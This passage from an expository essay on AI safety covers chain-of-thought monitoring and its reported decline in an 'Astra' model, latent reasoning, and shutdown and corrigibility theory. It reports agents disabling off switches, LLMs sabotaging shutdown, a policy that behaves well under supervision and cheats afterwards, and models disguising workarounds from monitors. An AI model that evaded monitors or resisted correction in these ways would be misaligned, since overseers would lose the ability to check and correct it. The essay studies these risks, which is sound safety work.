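Even with a perfect world model, designers would have to decide what Gᵢ should measure. This is easy when the concern is how close a knife is to a person. But Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would keep an agent capable of human-level research controllable or kind.

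LeCun's 2022 paper suggested giving agents drives similar to hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that an agent with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Leaving out hunger would not solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has a reason to stay switched on. And an agent may need curiosity to learn at all.

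LeCun also suggested social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain. He didn't say how to program them, so Byrnes sketches one possibility. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame on whether the robot is in people's company, interacting with them or being praised by them, whether the people are happy, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze its weights and build it into the intrinsic cost.

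Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it constantly. With equal weights, this scene would score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40, the maximum. As with Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, the planner could still find another fault after one was corrected. In Byrnes's other example, an agent edits films of happy people and discovers that certain textures raise the score. The agent could predict every result correctly and still exploit errors in the cost function.

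A fixed guardrail may also become inaccurate as the agent learns. If the guardrail takes the latent state as input, and further training changes how that state represents people, the guardrail may no longer measure what its designers intended.

Byrnes thinks kind drives are possible in principle, since most people have them, but LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to build them. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* also notes that LeCun's paper left the guardrail terms unspecified. LeCun's 2026 lecture shows these terms as labeled boxes in a diagram, with no formulas.

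People might be able to teach an agent its limits by example. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person drove a simulated racing car inside a learned world model, where crashes did no damage. The person then compared pairs of short clips from these drives, as in RLHF, but also gave a reason for each choice. A planner used the reward model learned from these choices and reasons to drive in the original game.

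The reasons determined how strongly each comparison counted. The reward model learned a reward R for each clip, with

P(person prefers clip A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

With Kazantzidis and colleagues' example weights, the target probability was 0.75 when a person preferred A to B for ordinary reasons. The reward model fits this target best when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. If the person chose A because B was unsafe, the target was 1, which pushes the two rewards as far apart as training allows. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that training with these reasons could make driving significantly safer, sometimes at the expense of performance or another aspect of safety. The method still relies on a person recognizing danger in a short clip, which is much harder with a misleading business plan than with a car driving onto the grass.

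LeCun answers such worries in general terms. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects agents with objectives and built-in guardrails to be safe by construction, and that he compares making them safe to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's rogue-agent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside badly designed sandboxes.

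That explanation doesn't favor LeCun's own design, because a planner that does exactly what people ask would cause the same trouble if they asked for the wrong thing and the sandbox failed to contain it. METR's investigation also found that many of the agents had identified the attack as outside their task. LeCun is unconcerned partly because he has a low opinion of LLMs' abilities, as Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports from a talk in Paris. The article ends by observing that the world models he intends to build seem to be the ones to worry about.

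The comparison with aircraft is more convincing for the products AMI Labs plans to build. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care. Chemical plant engineers already know which pressures and temperatures are dangerous and can write them as limits. They also have decades of accidents to learn from, which designers of a general-purpose agent do not.

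## Reading what the agent is thinking

A guardrail protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw. People can catch some of the others by reading an agent's reasoning before it acts, and can read it afterwards to find out what went wrong. This is easiest with LLM agents, which write much of their reasoning in English. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, says in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) that chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hope that people could spot an agent's schemes in its notes, but this also depends on the agent reasoning in words.

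A planner such as MuZero works with latent states, which nobody can read directly. Some LLMs now do part of their reasoning in latent states too.

### Why hard problems bring reasoning into the open

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out the main argument for reading chains of thought. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their argument starts from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading LLMs. A transformer passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't get from a high layer back to a low one unless the model writes a token and then reads it. The longest possible chain of reasoning steps is therefore roughly

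layers × tokens written

An LLM with 100 layers can take about 100 sequential steps before it has to write a token, so a problem that takes 5,000 sequential steps would need at least 50 tokens of written reasoning.

This shows only that long reasoning has to pass through the text. A model could still give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current LLMs generally don't, because pretraining gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do.

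Reinforcement learning also puts less pressure on the chain of thought than on the answer. The reward usually depends only on the result, so the model isn't directly trained to leave incriminating remarks out of its reasoning. Models that exploit flaws in their reward functions often write things like "Let's hack" before they do it. A monitor, usually another LLM, can flag such remarks so that a program blocks the action or a person reviews it.

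On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit useful but unreliable. They think the most severe harms, such as an AI secretly copying itself out of its developers' control, will probably require so much planning that the model has to write out its reasoning. But they leave open whether all serious harms do. For example, an agent with access to a hospital's records could destroy them with one short command.

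They also expect several ordinary changes in training to make chains of thought less informative:

- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, since a reward for correct answers does nothing to preserve it.
- If developers penalize suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the words without changing what it does.
- The same weights produce both the working and the answer, so training the answers to look good may affect the working too.
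- New architectures could let models reason at length without writing anything.

Korbak and colleagues accept that developers might sometimes have good reason to train the chain of thought directly. Training a model to reason in safer ways might improve its behavior enough to justify some loss of visibility into its reasoning.

### Readable, faithful and useful to a monitor

Suppose someone gives an LLM a mathematics problem with a note that says the answer is 17, and the LLM copies that answer. If it writes a tidy derivation and never mentions the note, its chain of thought is legible but unfaithful, because the derivation did not produce the answer. If it writes "17 p/n, skip chk", its chain of thought is faithful but hardly legible. If it writes the same derivation but mentions in passing that the note says 17, its chain of thought is still unfaithful, but a monitor could guess that the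 note influenced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a chain of thought can provide useful evidence even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

To test legibility, researchers can ask another LLM how easy the agent's written reasoning is to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for this that also checks coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If they insert a wrong number and the answer stays the same, the written calculation may have had little effect on it.

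Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer something about the model's behavior from what it reads. A common measure, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90 percent of the runs in which a model cheated and clears 80 percent of the honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears none of the honest ones.

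A monitor that scores well can still be impractical. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 out of 10,000 actions, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other actions. Over a million actions, it catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, which is a lot for people to review. But if the surrounding program can have the agent try again after an alarm, the false alarms add only about 1 percent to the work. Korbak and colleagues mention this kind of resampling as a reason an inaccurate monitor can still be useful.

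Hints need a different measure, because a model might have found the right answer without one. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adopts this score from a benchmark called MonitorBench:

score = min(F / R, 1)

Among runs that included the hint, F is the share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the hint. R is the smallest share of those answers that the hint could have caused. If a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time without a hint and 80 percent with one, the hint caused at least half of the correct answers in the runs that included it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30 percent of those answers to the hint, F is 0.3 and the monitor's score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

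### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The measurements, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), come mostly from a suite that Guan and co-authors introduced in 2025. In this suite, a monitor has to answer a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model tried to exploit a scoring system.

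OpenAI varied what the monitor could see, without trying to make Astra evade it. The table gives the results in terms of g-mean².

| What the monitor saw besides the task | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and were more often empty. But on two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A hint shifted its answers, but Astra wrote a reason that seemed unrelated to the hint. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organization, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly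 wrote that it was bypassing a restriction.

The better results from actions alone are only partly encouraging. On some tests, Astra's final answers referred more openly to the hint, but on another it scored higher because it was worse at hiding a violation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. Astra's result weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument, because fewer tasks are now hard enough that a model has to write out its reasoning. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

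Astra's chain of thought was still mostly readable. The institute found it more compressed than those of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, and had preliminary evidence that it became less legible in later turns of a long task. Astra also followed instructions about its chain of thought on 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The text becomes weaker evidence of a model's reasoning as the model gets better at shaping it on request. The institute did not complete tests of Astra as an agent and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

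OpenAI has not established why this happened, but it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the content of the chain of thought directly. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with its ability to work without writing out its reasoning. This is consistent with the warning that more reinforcement learning would erode monitorability, though the mechanism may differ from the drift into unreadable text that Korbak and colleagues described.

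OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behavior when a model is harder to monitor, because the monitor may miss more misbehavior. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 90 to 45 percent, the number of true flags would halve with no change in behavior. Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, so missed misbehavior probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

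OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so monitoring should still work best on the hardest tasks. The company warned that a similar decline in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehavior. It said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit, which it did not specify, without new ways to show that a model is aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a more pessimistic commentary on the system card, says that such monitoring will very likely be unable to do its present job in a year.

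### What a planner's latent states show

A latent state is a list of numbers, so what people can learn from it depends largely on what its designers trained it to contain. Dreamer's latent states are the easiest to interpret because its training includes reconstructing each observation. The part of the network that does this can also turn an imagined latent state into a picture, so developers can watch a short film of what the agent predicts. If a kitchen robot's film shows a glass falling off the table, they know that its world model predicted the accident.

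The film does not show why the agent prefers one future to another. The pictures would look the same whether the robot valued a clean table or the sound of breaking glass. Dreamer 3 imagines futures only during training, not when it acts, so its films don't record how it chose an action.

JEPA planners have no built-in way to produce such pictures. Fu and colleagues present the lack of pixel reconstruction as an advantage, because it keeps the models' latent states compact. Researchers can still train a probe to read off a particular fact, such as a block's position, or search recorded images for the one whose latent state is closest to the prediction. Neither method can recover a detail that the encoder has discarded. The goal is still readable, because a person supplied it as a picture.

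MuZero's latent states need not correspond to anything a person could observe, because its model learns only to predict rewards, values and policies. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well it does this. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards that followed a sequence of actions with those the model had predicted:

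error = | (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) |

Here each r is a real reward and each u is a predicted one. The error was close to zero for very short sequences and grew with length, even when the agent followed its usual policy. It was larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

In another experiment, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, so the search no longer favored familiar moves, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, but worked to some degree in the pole-balancing task. The policy had kept the search to actions for which the model was accurate.

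An auditor who reads MuZero's predictions would therefore find them least accurate for strange plans, which may be the plans that interest the auditor most. A wrong prediction doesn't show what would have happened, but it can still help explain a decision because it shows what result the agent expected. He and colleagues tested MuZero on small tasks with predictable rules, and they warn against applying the results directly to other designs.

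### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some latent states contain familiar ideas that nobody put there. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But a search for human concepts will miss any ideas that people don't have.

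Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas by comparing the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines in its search tree. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's latent space and solved

minimize the sum of |vᵢ|

subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the latent state after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the one after t moves of a worse line. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one after every move. Keeping the sum small leaves most of v's entries at zero, so the concept uses only a few features. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

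Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if another AI learned to play the relevant positions faster after seeing examples of it. They also required patterns in AlphaZero's games to reproduce the concept better than patterns in human games did. The second test removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first, according to their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

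| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, which suggests that people can learn something from the latent states of a system that has never seen human play. But the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the new puzzles may have been easier. All four studied AlphaZero's calculations, so there was no control group to show how much practice alone would have helped. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and in several final puzzles the grandmasters mentioned that move in their comments but played another.

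The experiment did not produce explanations in words. In one example, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as maneuvering pieces across the whole board. They say that such labels tend to oversimplify and that many concepts could explain why AlphaZero chooses one line over another.

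An auditor who already knows what to look for has an easier task. Schut and colleagues used labeled examples of human concepts to find matching directions inside AlphaZero's network. These directions correctly classified new positions 99 percent of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92 percent of the time for a set of strategic themes. About ten examples were often enough for a piece. Strengthening a theme's direction also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network was using the information. In principle, an auditor with examples of plans that do and don't disable the alarm could detect such plans the same way, but the chess results don't show how well this would work in less orderly environments.

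### Knowing where to look

Planners are easier to audit because their designers decide where the candidate plans and scores are stored. Ordinary program code runs MuZero's search, so developers can record every candidate it considers, along with the predicted rewards and values that Schrittwieser and colleagues define. An auditor could then find out whether a dangerous plan came second and how far it scored below the chosen plan. An LLM agent's chain of thought includes only the alternatives the agent happens to write down.

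The record also contains the actions themselves. In chess, a person can replay a planned sequence of moves on a board and see where it leads. That would be much harder to do with a robot whose actions are lists of motor commands, and most of the real world has no exact simulator.

The scores are harder to use. Suppose an agent that runs a shop gives one pricing plan a score of 0.9 and another 0.6. The first plan might score higher because it attracts more customers or because it hides a fee from them, and the score doesn't show which. If an LLM agent's chain of thought included a remark that customers won't notice the fee, the reason would be clear immediately.

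The record may also be incomplete. During training, MuZero's policy learns much of what its search finds, and the Sokoban network formed plans without a built-in planner. A planning agent could therefore do some of its reasoning outside the part designed for it. Even so, a known location for planning and a score for each candidate give interpretability researchers a better starting point than a large network with no labeled parts. The advantage would be much greater if they could reliably translate latent states into words, but nobody has shown this for a general-purpose agent.

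### Language models that reason without words

An ordinary LLM turns its final hidden state, the numbers in its last layer, into a token, and then reads that token as its next input. In 2024, researchers at Meta removed this step in a method called Coconut. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes how the LLM feeds its hidden state straight back in as the next input:

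- ordinary LLM: next input = embedding of the chosen token
- Coconut: next input = last hidden state

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits. A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought usually follows only one. Coconut outperformed written reasoning on certain logic problems that required a lot of search, but its intermediate steps were no longer words.

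Those steps may not amount to reasoning. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut's latent steps were far from the representations of any words in the vocabulary, and that disturbing them had little effect on the result. The paper concludes that they mostly acted as placeholders and that some of Coconut's gains may have come from shortcuts in the data. An auditor who translated the steps might learn very little about how the model reached its answer.

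Later methods keep some of the reasoning in discrete symbols or text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) has the LLM reason in abstract tokens. It also describes other work that alternates latent steps with ordinary text so that people can read part of the process. Abstract tokens are easier to record than hidden states, but no easier to understand unless someone works out what they stand for.

By September 2026 the issue affected a leading commercial model. Kahn reported that part of GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which each token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes the next one. If a 60-layer network runs 20 of its layers four times, each token passes through 40 + 20 × 4 = 120 layers, so the model can take twice as many reasoning steps between written tokens. According to Kahn, studies have shown that looped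 transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, answered that the company cares deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee who also co-authored the paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

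OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture does not explain the model's increased control over its chain of thought, though its loops are an obvious possible cause of its lower monitorability. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A new architecture doesn't have to make monitoring harder. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma that generates text by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. It was about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma, even though its shorter chains of thought would normally be expected to make it harder to monitor.

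Silver and Sutton expect the move away from words to go much further. They consider it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation, and think a self-learning system could discover more efficient ones. They also worry that an agent trained to reason like people will inherit human mistakes. For example, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. To correct such mistakes, they propose a world model that predicts the results of actions and improves when its predictions fail.

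The claim about efficiency is plausible, given the savings from looping. However, Coconut's uncertain results show that a richer medium does not automatically improve reasoning. The argument about inherited mistakes supports testing ideas against experience, which an agent can do in any medium. Scientists gave up explaining nature through spirits while writing in human languages. An agent could likewise run an experiment, find that its prediction was wrong and record the correction in English.

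Reasoning that isn't in human language can also be open to inspection. AlphaProof works in a formal language, so a program can check every step of its proofs, even if they look strange to mathematicians. Silver and Sutton mention both symbolic and continuous computation as possible replacements for human language, and which one an agent used would make a large difference to an auditor.

Whether people can read an agent's reasoning depends more on the medium it reasons in than on whether it has a world model. An LLM agent that consults a text simulator has a world model and predicts in words, while Coconut has no separate world model and reasons in hidden states. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could use an LLM to choose actions during planning or to simulate their consequences. Such a planner could keep its predictions in text, but this would take more computation, and its developers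 would still have to check that the text reflected what the planner was doing.

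## Stopping, correcting and re-testing an agent

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if people can act on what they find, by switching the agent off or changing how it behaves. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists such corrections. An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to resist them.

### The value of disabling a switch

Suppose a planning agent values a finished task at 10 and an unfinished one at 0. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The agent can rule this out by disabling the switch, which costs 1. Its planner compares two plans:

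- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Disabling the switch is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent disables the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. In general, disabling the switch pays whenever

q · V > c

where q is the chance that someone will use the switch, V is the value of finishing and c is the cost of disabling it. If q were 5 percent, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9.5, and the agent would not touch it.

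The calculation makes three assumptions about the agent. First, its world model must represent the switch and what happens when someone uses it, which MuZero's model of chess does not. Second, the agent must be able to disable the switch, as it might if it controls the computer it runs on. Third, its value function must count only the finished task. If the function also scored tampering with the switch at −20, disabling the switch would be worth −11.

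An LLM learns about off switches from human text, so an LLM agent may be able to predict what a switch does without ever having encountered one. But the agent samples its actions, so what it does about the switch depends on which actions training has made likely.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines in detail. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it less or more likely to be pressed. The agent has consistent preferences, takes its own later choices into account, and cares only about what happens after it acts, not whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it prefers what it expects to happen when it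 is off, it will reliably try to get the button pressed, which is also a problem for anyone who wants the task done.

Thorstad objects that this leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to stop. In the switch example, suppose an operator asks the agent to shut down, and the agent concludes that there is a 20 percent chance that finishing the task would cause harm, which it values at −50. Continuing is then worth

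0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent complies. This idea underlies cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which resembles the earlier proposal for an agent that learns its user's goal from feedback. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request, whatever happens afterwards, which would violate Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

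Thorstad's reply works only if the agent gives weight to the harm or to the request. An agent that values only finishing the task still gets 9 by disabling the switch. Thorstad argues that people who worry about shutdown need to show that agents will be this indifferent. Byrnes has tried to show this for agents trained by reward, which he expects to disregard people by default. The reply is therefore more persuasive when applied to LLM agents, which have learned from human text why someone might urgently ask a machine to stop.

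The same difference matters for a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would make it behave well in training. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favors shutting down, swapping the rewards for these two states gives one that favors staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. When there are many such states to choose from, most of the possible reward functions favor staying on.

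Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because agents generalize from what they have learned. He writes that a model which has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a fair description of LLMs, but the agents in the earlier maze and key-collecting experiments generalized much less sensibly.

Some researchers try to remove the motive for resisting shutdown. Thorstad describes a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds without preferring a long run to a short one. They measured neutrality as

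neutrality = −Σ P(length) · log₂ P(length)

which is highest when the agent makes every possible length equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible neutrality, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that this can waste a lot of value. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 9, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5. The loss may be acceptable for an agent that could do great harm, but a company would have little reason to accept it for one that sorts invoices.

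### How interruptions affect learning

The switch example takes the agent's values as given. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that whether an agent learns to value avoiding interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though its designers want it to fetch boxes.

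Orseau and Armstrong's solution makes the interruption a temporary change in the agent's policy. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows a different rule, such as "stop moving", and then returns to its own policy. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both learn Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, by moving their estimates towards a target:

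Q-learning target = r + γ · (highest Q among the possible next actions)

Sarsa target = r + γ · (Q of the next action actually taken)

If an operator forces the agent's next action, Sarsa uses the value of that action in its update target, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the operator allowed it.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving to a place where an operator sometimes forces an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and moving is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2 if nobody interferes. If the operator interferes at least half the time, moving is worth at most

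1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

Sarsa learns to stay away from the operator because its update target uses the action the operator forced, while Q-learning keeps moving towards the place where the operator can interrupt it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target instead uses the action its own policy would have chosen.

In the switch example, an agent that ignored interruptions would value leaving the switch alone at 10 and disabling it at 9. It would leave the switch alone because its calculation doesn't include the possibility of someone using it.

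These results assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't always work at first, and its reliability may approach 100 percent only gradually. The results describe what the agent learns in the long run, but give little information about how it behaves before then.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an ideal planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The planner finds the first model on a fixed list that fits everything it has observed and follows the best plan for that model, but sometimes explores at random. With small changes, it is safely interruptible on average over time. This is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. But no real computer could run the planner, and its interruption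 button works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1) at step t, which is only about 93 percent after a million steps.

A drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent doesn't plan for interruptions, so a robot won't put down a tray of glasses before its nightly shutdown at 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. They also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward function, so their method protects the agent's goal from the side effects of interruption but doesn't correct errors in it.

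### Agents that work around an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any case in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. An override might come from a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. The paper distinguishes two ways for an agent to avoid an override. The agent can change its surroundings, for example by hiding or disabling a switch, or it can change its policy to look acceptable to whoever inspects it.

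They tested four algorithms, including the modified Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and keeps those with the highest total reward. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in a small grid where a supervisor might stop it unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky along the way, which earned a small reward but made its later movements erratic.

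The most revealing test offered the agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. The reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit in both places:

| | Honest work | Exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3. These were the results of the three tests:

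| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | What it does under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets −3 |
| Modified Sarsa | No | Yes | The same |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the unsupervised simulation, exploits the flaw and gets 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation, exploits the flaw in reality and gets 3 |

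In all 100 training runs of the supervision test, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved well while the supervisor was checking it and cheated afterwards. Selecting policies by total reward was enough to produce this behaviour, without a world model or any concept of a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's failure arguably preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

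The whisky results show that ignoring overrides can also be harmful, because an algorithm that ignores the supervisor's override also ignores the whisky's effect on its movements. Designers can sometimes get both cases right by choosing which action to record. If they record the action the agent chose, the agent treats the override as part of how the world works and learns to avoid it. If they record the action the agent carried out, Q-learning ignores the override. Designers could therefore record chosen actions for whisky and executed actions for the supervisor, but only if they know in advance which overrides the agent should avoid and which it should ignore. The method also fails if the override depends on more than what the policy would do in the current situation, as the supervisor's check did.

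Langlois and Everitt's proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every situation and action, not to neural networks. Neither they nor Orseau and Armstrong tested MuZero or an LLM. MuZero learns its values from the rewards that follow its moves, and interruptions can reduce those rewards, so it would probably learn to avoid interruptions, as ordinary Sarsa does. RLVR strengthens whole attempts that scored well, so it is more like the evolution strategy. If a monitor halted some attempts during training and these scored 0, the LLM could raise its score either by behaving better or by evading the monitor.

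*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports tests in which several leading LLMs sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers dispute whether this shows a drive to continue or confusion about priorities, because Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the resistance vanished in Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Both explanations fit the switch example, where the agent has an unfinished task and no wish to survive.

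### Correction by retraining

Developers usually correct a faulty agent by changing its training. They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. When the boat in the racing game circled for points, developers could have added rewards for passing waypoints along the course.

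Developers can stop, correct and re-test the boat-game agent today because it can't prevent them from doing so. Its plans cover only the game, so its mistakes are visible and its developers can always start over. This is why reinforcement learning can produce impressive systems even though nobody has a general solution to reward hacking.

Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around its developers, the way someone packs a lunch if they think the cafeteria may be closed. As in the switch example, an agent that expects its developers to retrain it if they see a certain behavior can hide that behavior, or copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

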